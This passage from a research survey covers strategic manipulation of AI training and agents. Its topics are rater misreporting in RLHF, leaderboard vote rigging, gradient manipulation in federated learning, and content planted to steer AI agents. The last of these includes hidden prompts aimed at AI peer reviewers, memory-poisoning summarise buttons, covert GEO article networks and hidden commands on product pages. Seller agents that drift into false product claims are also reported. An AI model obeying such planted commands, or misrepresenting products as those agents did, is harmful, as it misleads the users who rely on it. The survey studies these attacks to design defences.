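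Choosing the dictator by lottery keeps raters honest but does not remove the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, and they all share a second choice that they like almost as much. The lottery always picks somebody's favourite, which gives a total welfare of about 1, and never the shared second choice, which would give almost 10. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has, so the bound gets worse as raters are added.

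### A median of fitted preferences

The theorem does not apply to the median in the five-rater example because the raters cannot hold just any ranking. Someone whose ideal is 9, for instance, must prefer 6 to 5. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem in a similar way, by assuming that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each feature's weight, with the feature set as high as possible if the weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative.

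Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate θ to each rater's choices. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE, meaning the θ that makes those choices most probable.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the θ behind the rater's choices.
3. Take one θ from each region and find the median feature by feature, and repeat this for every possible combination to get a set of plausible medians.
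4. Rate each policy by its welfare under the least favourable of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

If the algorithm knew every reported θ exactly, lying would never pay. A rater who already wants more speed cannot change the sign of the median by claiming to want it even more, and claiming to want less can only hurt. With limited data, estimation errors can flip a sign, which leaves some room for manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rater gains at most

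C κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by misreporting. Here C is a constant, and κᵢ is smaller when the rater's comparisons reveal more about every policy that training might produce. Four times as many comparisons per rater roughly halve the possible gain.

The loss of welfare compared with the best policy has a similar bound,

C √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as raters join, but the second grows. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term steady, or eight times as many in total. The bound also holds if raters adopt any strategy that is never worse for them than the alternatives, because such a strategy may exaggerate a preference but never reverse it.

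These guarantees assume that an assistant can set speed and price independently, but real suppliers trade one against the other. The first term also requires the median preference to approach the mean as more raters join. This happens when opinions are spread symmetrically, but it can fail otherwise. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the algorithm suppresses a feature that is valuable on average, however many raters take part. Strategyproofness also covers only one rater at a time, so it does not protect against someone with several accounts.

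Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a theoretical guarantee for their algorithm but run no experiments, so it has not been tested with real raters or language models.

### When ordinary RLHF rewards honesty

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They assume that the assistant gets the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it chooses between answers with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores instead of always giving the top-scoring answer. Under these assumptions, its average effect on each rater is the same as if it picked a rater at random for each question and copied that person's choice.

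Under this procedure, a rater who lies about a question only makes the assistant more likely to answer it in a way that rater considers wrong. The two raters who chose the useless draft over the cheap one would sometimes receive the useless draft. However, honesty is fully optimal only if honest raters always pick the draft they prefer. If honest raters who prefer the faster draft choose it 73% of the time, a strategic rater can still gain influence by choosing it every time.

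This result and the Borda result differ mainly in how the fitted scores are used. The incentive to lie about the useless draft arises when the policy picks the single highest-scoring draft, so a developer who trains the assistant hard towards that draft brings the incentive back.

Copying a random rater can also waste a lot of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit when a few people care intensely about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. But some of those annotators did worse than they would have under a model that chose at random. The calculations used preferences fitted to existing choices, so they do not test whether people would answer honestly.

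This procedure also does not solve the problem of fake accounts. If five raters supply equal numbers of choices, each controls 20% of the total. If one of them adds three fake accounts that each supply the same number, that rater controls four of the eight accounts and half of the choices.

### Payments and accuracy-based weights

Another approach uses payments to discourage dishonesty. Under a VCG payment, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes the others. In the example with speed and savings, the first rater's lie causes the second rater a loss of 0.5. After paying that charge, the first rater gets 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 from lying, compared with 0.5 from honesty, which incurs no charge.

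Several proposed payment schemes for RLHF extend this idea. They require everybody's preferences to be expressed in a common currency, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. VCG also includes the supplier's profit in the total to maximise, so a supplier with $20,000 at stake could honestly declare that interest, pay the charge and still get the assistant to recommend its gloves. Peer prediction methods reward reports by comparing them with one another when nobody can check the truth.

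In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) reward workers with influence instead of money. In each round, workers report how likely one of two answers is to be correct, and the platform trains its model on a weighted average of the reports. Everyone starts with the same weight. Once the platform learns the right answer, it adjusts each worker's weight according to how accurate their report was.

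A score based on squared error shows why this can encourage honesty, although Hao and Duan's rule need not take this exact form. If a worker believes there is a 70% chance of congestion on a road, reporting 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. A worker who wants influence in later rounds therefore does better by reporting 70%.

Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism keeps workers truthful and that its total shortfall over T rounds, compared with following the most accurate worker, grows in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks over time. With the median, the total shortfall can grow at a constant rate even when everyone is honest, because the median never gives the best worker full weight. Unlike Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan also ran fine-tuning experiments on real datasets, in which their mechanisms beat the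 alternatives.

The mechanism depends on someone eventually learning the right answer. For traffic, Hao and Duan point to the nearly 40,000 sensors under California's roads. The hospital could likewise check a delivery date, but it cannot measure whether a recommendation strikes the right balance between comfort and price. A supplier's rater could earn a high weight by predicting delivery dates honestly, then use that weight to slant judgements that nobody can check.

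Developers can also train a neural network to aggregate the reported preferences and penalise it whenever a simulated participant finds a profitable lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of such methods, warns that a network may pass this test only because the search for profitable lies was too weak, in which case a more determined participant could still find one.

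### Do raters behave strategically?

Most raters are hired to do a job. They may not know how the developer will combine their choices, and many may never use the finished model. Cai and Li (2025) note in *Users as Annotators* that large AI companies employ full-time annotators, whose work they can monitor. These conditions make the Borda example somewhat less plausible, because its two raters had to realise that promoting a useless draft would help their favourite. But a rater can always pick the draft with faster delivery without working that out, and some raters from the glove trade will have a stake in the result.

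Some raters are users rather than employees. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which is better, and Cai and Li point out that OpenAI has little control over the quality of those choices. They propose drawing the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than careless users, who choose at random. This test would probably miss a strategic user who answers honestly except on the topic they want to bias.

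A deeper objection is that raters may have no settled preference to misreport. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an opinion on the spot or answer without having one. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistencies did not average out.

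These results suggest that careless answers may currently distort training more than strategic ones do, but they do not make strategic rating less dangerous. If removing some raters changes the verdicts, a small organised group might change them too, and its slant would be hard to distinguish from the existing inconsistency.

Evidence that people misreport for gain is easier to find outside RLHF. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. They also cite workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who lie about their background or equipment to qualify for better-paid work, not to influence a shared result.

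Public leaderboards come closer to RLHF, and developers have a clear motive to manipulate them because a high rank is good publicity. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could promote a chosen model or demote its competitors if the site had no protection against bots.

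*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) recreated the leaderboard from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Adding hundreds of votes, less than 0.1% of the existing total, was enough to improve a model's rank. The most efficient strategies also used votes on pairs of other models, because the rating system links every model's score to the others. The two raters in the Borda example exploited the same kind of link.

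Neither experiment was run on the live site, so they show that rigging is feasible and cheap but not that anyone has done it. The first team worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, including logins and a test to keep out bots, which they estimate make an attack substantially more expensive. The second team tested several defences and concluded that sites need stronger ones. Logins make fake accounts harder to create, but they would not stop an AI developer's employees from voting for its model under their real names.

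## Manipulated updates when competitors train a model together

A glove supplier with no influence over the raters may still help train a model that the purchasing assistant uses, such as the one that predicts late deliveries. The supplier could then submit updates that slant the model's predictions or make them unreliable.

### How federated learning works

In federated learning, firms train a model together by sharing updates instead of their records. In its basic form, each firm's update is a gradient, which describes how changing each parameter would affect the model's errors on that firm's records. A server averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors, and starts the next round. Training can take thousands of rounds.

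With no records to check a gradient against, the server can only compare it with the other firms' gradients.

### Why a rival's bad model is worth money

Competitors gain from pooling what they know, but each would gain more if only its own model improved. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, illustrate this with taxi firms that use a model to schedule their drivers. A better model lowers a firm's cost per kilometre. In one version of their market, with two firms, the first firm's profit is the square of

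q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / (4 − γ²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two firms' costs per unit and γ measures how similar their services are. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both costs start at 0.4. If a shared model cuts both costs to 0.3, each firm's profit rises by 36%. If only the first firm's cost falls, its profit rises by 49%. The first firm therefore has good reason to join the training, and also a reason to make sure its rival learns as little as possible from it. When γ is 0, the firms do not compete and the second reason disappears.

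### A game of estimating an average

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, worked out what such firms would do. Their simplest case has a single round, in which N firms want to estimate the same unknown average. Suppose five glove suppliers want to know how long customs clearance takes on average, and each has its own sample of shipments. A firm's reward is

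(rivals' mean squared error) − λ × (its own squared error),

so a firm with a large λ cares mostly about being right, and one with a small λ cares mostly about its rivals being wrong. Each firm should send its true sample mean, x̄, but may instead send

m = x̄ + αξ + b,

where ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance one, α sets the amount of noise, and b is a bias that the firm chooses. The server averages the five messages and sends everyone the result.

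A firm can remove its own distortion from its copy of the shared estimate. Suppose one of five suppliers has records that give a mean of 10 days, but it reports 15. The server's average rises by 5/5 = 1 day. The supplier knows this and subtracts 1 from its own copy, while the other four use an estimate that is a day too high. A constant shift like this is a planted bias, whereas random noise is not, because it has no consistent direction. But the supplier's reward does not depend on the direction of its rivals' errors, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 days instead would raise their expected squared error by the same amount.

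The other firms can protect themselves by giving more weight to their own data. Let v be the expected squared error of a firm that uses only its own sample, and suppose every rival adds independent noise with variance A² but no bias. A firm that chooses the best weighting then has an expected squared error of

v(v + A²) / (Nv + A²).

With five firms and v = 1, the error is 0.2 if everyone is honest, 0.33 if A² = 1 and 0.87 if A² = 25. As A² grows, the error approaches 1, which is the error each firm would have if it trained alone.

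The firm's own noise does not appear in this formula, so extra distortion does not hurt the sender, but it does hurt any rival that still gives the shared result some weight. This is why firms stop reporting honestly. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no firm would want to depart alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium with finite amounts of noise and bias, because some firm can always gain by adding more distortion.

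The collapse depends on firms being able to send wildly implausible numbers. If something caps the noise, every firm adds as much as the cap allows, but a large group can still average much of it away. With 500 firms and A² = 25, the error is about 0.05, which is far worse than the 0.002 they would get if every firm reported honestly, but far better than a firm would get working alone.

### Charging firms for standing apart

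The server does not know the true clearance time, so it cannot fine a firm for being wrong. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for online ratings, gets round this by paying people according to how well their reports help to predict other people's. Dorner and colleagues adapt the idea by charging each firm

C × (its message − the average message)²

and sharing out the proceeds among the other firms. The server keeps nothing, and if everyone is honest, each firm's expected net payment is zero.

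The supplier that reported 15 instead of 10 gains 1 unit of reward, because its rivals' squared error rises by 1 on average. Its message has moved 5 days and the average has moved 1, so it stands 4 days further out and its charge rises by 16C. It gets C back, because it has also moved the average away from the other firms and so raised their charges. The lie costs 15C on balance and pays only if C is below 1/15. For N firms, the charge deters lying when

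C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1).

The condition cannot hold for two firms. Their updates are always equally far from the average of the two, so their payments cancel and the server cannot identify which firm lied.

Honesty is then an equilibrium, because a firm does best by telling the truth if the others do. It is not the only equilibrium, however, and firms that coordinate can gain at the expense of honest ones. Suppose three of the five suppliers each add 5 days. The average moves by 3, leaving the colluders 2 days away from it and the two honest firms 3 days away. Ignoring ordinary differences between their samples, each honest firm pays a net 3.75C and each colluder receives a net 2.5C. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to withstand small coalitions but acknowledge that a large one could shift the average and reduce its members' penalties. They also cite a 2014 peer-prediction experiment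 in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed.

### Returning a noisier answer instead

Charges require a currency that all the firms value and a way to collect payment. Without these, the server can punish a suspect by sending it a worse estimate. Each firm receives the average plus random noise whose variance is C times the squared distance between the firm's message and the average. A firm that distorts its message therefore damages its own copy too, and it cannot subtract the noise that the server added.

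The original proof had a gap because a firm that cares enough about hurting its rivals can ignore the server's answer, rely on its own data, and send unlimited noise without harming itself. Dorner and colleagues found the missing condition when they used a language model to try to formalise their results in the proof checker Lean. The corrected theorem requires every firm to give the server's answer some minimum weight. Raising C lowers that minimum, so the theorem can cover firms that barely use the answer.

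But a high C also hurts honest firms, because their samples differ by chance and the server adds noise to their copies too. With five firms, v = 1 and λ = 1, setting C to 1 keeps a firm honest if it gives its own data less than about 82% of the weight, but raises an honest firm's error from 0.2 to 0.6. Setting C to 10 raises the limit to about 98%, but the error becomes 0.93, which leaves almost no benefit from sharing. Payments avoid this loss because they move money between firms without making anyone's estimate worse.

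### Tests on handwriting and tweets

The theory covers less when training takes many rounds, as real training does. Dorner and colleagues let firms add noise to their gradients, in amounts fixed before training starts, but not a directed bias. They argue that if the server could shift its estimate to counter a fixed bias, it would cancel that bias at any equilibrium. This leaves open how a real server would learn the bias's direction and size, which a supplier trying to make one rival look unreliable would keep secret.

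They tested the charges on two public datasets. FeMNIST contains 817,851 handwritten characters from 3,597 people, and each writer represented a firm. At each of 10,650 steps, three randomly chosen writers sent gradients for a small image-recognition network. A third of the writers added noise and the rest were honest. The other dataset consists of tweets, which the model classified by sentiment. Without manipulation, the models reached 86% accuracy on the characters and 68% on the tweets.

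The dishonest writers' reward was the final model's loss, a measure of its errors, minus their net charges, so they represented firms that wanted only to do harm. Without charges, adding noise increased this reward. On FeMNIST, the strongest noise discussed raised the loss by 0.042, and a C of 0.00005 was enough to make it unprofitable. Even with C four times as high, 90% of writers paid less than 0.006 on average when everyone was honest. On the tweets, a lower noise level raised the loss by more, 0.079, so deterrence needed larger charges. At the highest setting, the 90th percentile of honest writers' payments was 0.034.

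Taking the median of the gradients instead of the mean did not remove the incentive to add noise. The median reduced the effect of a given amount of noise, but dishonest competitors could do as much damage as before by adding more. Charges based on distance from the median still made honesty the better choice.

The experimenters set the noise levels themselves and compared the rewards, so these tests show which choice would have earned a higher reward, but not what firms would choose. The tests also didn't cover planted bias, because all the manipulation was random noise.

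### When the firms' data differ

The analysis so far assumes that the firms' data come from a common source. In practice, one supplier may ship mostly by sea and another by air, and each wants a model that predicts its own deliveries well. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that firms then have a reason to exaggerate their updates even if they wish each other no harm.

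In one of their examples, four firms choose a single number x, and each firm's loss grows with the squared distance from its own ideal. The ideals are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the loss of the firm that wants 2 grows three times as fast as the others'. Honest training settles on x = 1.25. If the firm that wants 0 triples its gradient, training settles on 0.94. That firm's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the firm that wants 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The exaggeration is planted bias rather than random noise because it always pulls the model towards the same firm's ideal.

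Chakarov and colleagues charge each firm based on the squared length of its gradient update, minus the average squared length of the other firms' updates. Tripling an update therefore multiplies the first part of the charge by nine. They tested the charge with three simulated firms, one of which scaled up its gradients, on FeMNIST, tweets and next-character prediction in Shakespeare's plays. The charge removed the gain from exaggeration on FeMNIST and Shakespeare, while on the tweets exaggeration had brought little gain even without it.

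A charge based on an update's length can't catch all manipulation, because a firm might turn its update in a profitable direction without making it longer. Chakarov and colleagues extend their proof to updates that point in a different direction, but only if the component in the honest update's direction is at least as long as the honest update, so that any turn also adds length.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, criticise both earlier schemes for leaving a small incentive to cheat in every round, because the possible gain can grow without limit over a long training run. In their own scheme, neighbouring firms exchange models directly, without a server. After each step, they compare how sharply each model has changed direction, and the firm with the sharper change pays the other. Chen and Wang prove that if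 the other firms are honest, a firm's total gain from amplifying its gradient or adding noise stays finite however long training lasts. In tests with five simulated firms in a ring, two of which manipulated their gradients, large enough payments made honesty the best choice for those two.

Holding firms to stricter honesty in this scheme requires larger payments, which might discourage them from joining. The scheme also depends on firms wanting a good model. Chen and Wang exclude participants that want only to disrupt training, and note that such a participant could earn money by repeatedly sending very small gradients.

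### Averages that withstand bad updates

Byzantine-robust averaging makes no assumption about why a firm sends a bad update. The server replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. One takes the median of each parameter's updates, as in the example of the five raters. The other, the trimmed mean, discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

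These rules limit the damage but cannot remove it. If a share s of the N firms is Byzantine and each firm has n records from the same source, Yin and colleagues show that, at least for a well-behaved class of training problems, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

s/√n + 1/√(nN).

Suppose each firm has 10,000 records and 10% of the firms are Byzantine. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms are 0.001 with 100 firms. With 10,000 firms, the second term falls to 0.0001, but the first stays at 0.001. In Dorner and colleagues' estimation game with payments, by contrast, every firm has a reason to be honest, and the error keeps shrinking as firms join.

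Differences between honest firms make the problem harder. A supplier that serves remote islands may truthfully report that most of its deliveries are late, and its update may look just like sabotage. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that this leaves an error that no amount of training removes, proportional to

κG² / (1 − κB²).

G measures how much honest firms' gradients differ even when the shared model fits them well on average, and B measures how much those differences grow when it fits badly. The constant κ describes the averaging rule, and with b Byzantine firms out of N it cannot be smaller than b/(N − 2b). With ten firms, that minimum is 1/3 if two are Byzantine and 2 if four are. If B is zero, going from two Byzantine firms to four can therefore multiply the lowest achievable error by six. Ruan and colleagues also show that firms can remove the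 error from random noise in their gradients by sending a running average of recent gradients, but not the error from real differences in their data.

The rules give no protection once the share of bad participants passes a certain limit. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) puts that limit at no more than 1/(2 + B²). That upper bound is half when B is zero and a third when B is one.

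Payments are therefore suited to dealing with self-interested firms, while robust averages limit what a few saboteurs can do. Dorner and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, and their test with the median suggests that a server can use both together.

The island supplier does badly under either approach. A robust average may discard its unusual update, and a charge on distance makes the supplier pay for it. Dorner and colleagues warn that such firms may not take part, even though the model may need their data most. They recommend keeping C low and charging only firms, not individuals.

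### Rewarding data instead of updates

Firms could also share their data directly, which gives whoever runs the scheme more to check. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, let participants submit anything, including fake data based on the real data they collected. Their participants are not rivals and cheat only to save the cost of collecting data. Comparing each submission with the others can still make honesty an equilibrium without payments, but Clinton and colleagues prove that no worthwhile scheme in this setting can make honesty the best choice whatever the others do.

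*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also requires rewards to be fair. A trusted mediator values each dataset by how much more probable it makes a set of test data under an agreed statistical model. The mediator keeps the test data hidden because firms that knew it could submit only the records that matched it. Rewarding quantity instead would let firms gain by submitting duplicates.

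The mediator then pays each firm according to what its data would add to every possible group of the other firms. The best-known measure of this is the Shapley value. If two suppliers hold identical records worth 10, each receives 5, because the second copy adds nothing. Sim and colleagues prove that a firm maximises its expected reward by submitting its true data if it expects the others to do the same and everyone agrees on the statistical model.

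The researchers compared honesty with five kinds of cheating, including withholding half the data, submitting three copies and adding mislabelled examples. In most of the tests, with three data sources each, honesty earned the most. When the researchers added enough noise to the test data, withholding or corrupting data sometimes earned more.

When the mediator has no test data of its own, Sim and colleagues hold back part of each firm's data and use it to value the other firms' contributions. A firm still gets the largest reward by being honest, but in their tests one of three sources could lower the other two's rewards by submitting mislabelled examples. Their proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that firms care only about their own rewards. A competitor might accept a smaller reward to reduce its rivals' rewards, the motive central to Dorner and colleagues' analysis.

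In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) account for rivalry directly by assuming that firms with more accurate models attract more customers, and that a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its model's accuracy. Their contract gives the firm with the most data all the other firms' records, and gives each of the others just enough data to raise its accuracy by the same proportion.

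Suppose a model trained on x records has an accuracy of x/(x + 100), and two firms have 300 and 100 records. The larger firm receives all 100 of the smaller firm's records, which raises its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The smaller firm receives only about 14 records, enough to raise its accuracy from 50% to 53.3%. Both accuracies rise by the same proportion, 6.7%, so neither firm takes customers from the other. If the smaller firm declares only 50 of its records, it helps its rival less but receives only about three records in return. If market shares are proportional to accuracy, it then loses almost all the profit it would have gained from sharing.

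Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that the contract is strategyproof against such under-reporting when each additional record improves accuracy by less than the one before. In simulations with hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, the contract raised profits by between 8% and 68%. Although the accuracy curves did not fully meet the proof's condition, a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by hiding data, or 1.4% when two firms hid data at once.

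The guarantee covers only how many records a firm declares. Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that every record is genuine and comes from the same source. A supplier could declare all its delivery records, hand over copies with altered dates, and keep the accurate originals for itself.

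## Content and options planted to steer other parties' agents

A glove supplier can influence the purchasing assistant by writing some of the material it uses, which includes web pages, its notes about users and the product lists it chooses from. The supplier does not need to rate the assistant's drafts or help train its models.

### False claims, selective claims and commands

Suppose a supplier's gloves passed four safety tests and failed a fifth. The supplier's web page could give false evidence by claiming five passes, or selective evidence by describing the four passes and omitting the failure. Manheim calls the first tactic input spoofing and the second filtering. The page can also contain text meant for the model rather than human readers, such as a command to recommend these gloves.

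The hospital can refute a false claim by checking the test records. A page that omits some test results may contain no false claim to refute, but a marketplace can reveal the omissions by requiring every supplier to report the same five tests. A command planted in a page works only because language models do not reliably separate information from instructions.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

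In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The text was white or in tiny type, so human readers would miss it but a language model would not. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on one preprint server and none on four others. Ten only demanded a positive review, while three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because authors can insert the text for the review and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

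The authors stood to gain a publication. Some admitted that the practice was inappropriate, but others defended it as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this defense hard to believe, because an author setting a real trap would request something useless to them, such as a review of a different paper.

Lin does not trace any effect on the reviews these 18 papers received. In an earlier experiment he cites, injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own small test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism, so the risk depends partly on how reviewers use the model.

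Journals can screen for hidden text by comparing the words in the file with those a character-recognition program reads from an image of the page. Words that appear only in the file are invisible to human readers. No one has to judge what the words mean, but the test would miss an instruction printed in ordinary type.

Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Lin considers a ban impractical because nobody can reliably detect AI assistance. He prefers controlled use, as at the AI conference AAAI, which now gives every paper an AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews.

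### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants store notes about a user's preferences and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add their own notes. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 different instructions from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

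The companies placed the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request included both the summary task and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies hoped the assistant would cite or recommend them in future. Freely available tools made such a button as easy to add as a plug-in.

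These figures show that companies tried to plant notes, but not how often they succeeded. Microsoft did not measure whether the notes changed any recommendations. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred when its researchers tried to reproduce them.

Microsoft's defences include filtering known patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users inspect and delete stored notes. Separation is likely to help less against these buttons than against text hidden in a document, because the click submits the company's words as if the user had typed them. Recording which link led to each note could help where separation doesn't, since the hospital could then see that its supposed preference for a glove brand came from that brand's website.

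### Articles written for assistants to find

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI assistants will use it in their answers. It can be harmless, as when a supplier states its delivery times clearly. But some firms sell a covert version, in which they write promotional articles for clients and publish them through accounts that look independent.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such network in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, then searched for the names of other clients of the accounts that published the articles. They also looked for further accounts that promoted the same brands in a coordinated way. This led them to 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion, across three content platforms. In a sample from Bilibili, a video and article platform, an annotator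 found that about 92% of the accounts assigned to the network did belong to it.

The accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili the median account had nine followers, so the content was evidently meant for search engines and AI assistants. Nearly all the lesser-known clients sold ordinary goods and services, and a typical article ranked several products and put the client's first.

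The researchers also put buyers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 20% if it includes every page that named the client, though some of those pages were genuine coverage. In a separate test, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%.

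It is less clear that the articles caused these mentions. Clients with more articles did not appear in more answers, and some clients had independent coverage. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 provided better evidence of an effect. It showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days, a result that no existing reputation could explain.

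China already requires advertisers to make their advertising identifiable, and after the broadcast its internet regulator began a campaign against malicious GEO. The share of the network's Bilibili articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, but the number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast. In September, the accounts promoting one bicycle brand abruptly switched to articles that called such rankings misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing, and a filter for rankings would have missed these articles.

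Tang, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend examining accounts as well as content. A platform can notice when several accounts write about the same obscure brand on the same day, even if each article looks normal. Baidu is especially well placed to do this. Its assistant cited the network more than any other assistant did, mainly through articles on Baidu's own publishing platform.

Planted material might also reach a model through its training data. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* suggested that companies could release biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it and build worse products. The article gives no example of a company that has done this.

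### Sellers and shopping agents in simulated markets

Researchers can measure the effect of a seller's claims more easily in a simulated market, because they know which choice is best. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

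The researchers compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulative ones. Three used fake credentials, false claims of popularity or scare stories about competitors, and the other two contained commands to the customer's agent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, the commands often diverted every payment to the manipulator. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the differences between the tested models now matter more than the exact rates.

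Every model also had a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. The agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A glove supplier could therefore win orders by replying quickly instead of improving its gloves. A marketplace might prevent this by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together. The stronger models had little preference for any position in a list of search results, which suggests this could work.

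In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that were themselves AI agents. The products were real software tools for collecting data, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Buyer agents chose a tool for each of 360 questions by reading short descriptions of the tools. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

Each seller agent saw its own tool's specifications, a sample of its output, and its rivals' descriptions and sales. Its instructions were to get selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. Over 19 rounds of rewriting, sellers on all five models tested began claiming that their tools returned data that the tools usually did not return.

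With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers still found suitable tools. With the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools were hard to tell apart. Buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. One tool that could answer none of the questions won orders because its description presented it as something else. The sellers' claims had become as uninformative as the reports in Aryal and colleagues' game when the reporting party says "high" regardless of its data.

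In a rerun on Amazon, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild with Gemini too. But vendors write their own agents' instructions and have a reason to leave that sentence out. Tang, Bai and colleagues propose that platforms instead publish records of what each tool has returned. This would work less well for gloves, because a platform can log a delivery date but not comfort.

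Platform rules also work only if the platform wants buyers to choose well. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which the platform decides how to present products and the sellers decide how to describe them. Both exploit the shopping agent's biases, and their tactics reinforce each other without any agreement. The simulation gives the shopping agent fixed biases, so it may overstate the harm if agents improve.

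### The sellers' prisoner's dilemma

Once one supplier manipulates the assistant, its rivals have a reason to do the same. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tested such manipulation on live AI search engines with web pages for made-up products. Hidden commands raised the rate at which Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended the made-up cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands.

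They then gave the search engines four competing pages and varied how many contained an attack. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many rivals also attacked. But as more sellers attacked, the search engines recommended every product less often than when nobody attacked, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by attacking but all are worse off if everyone does.

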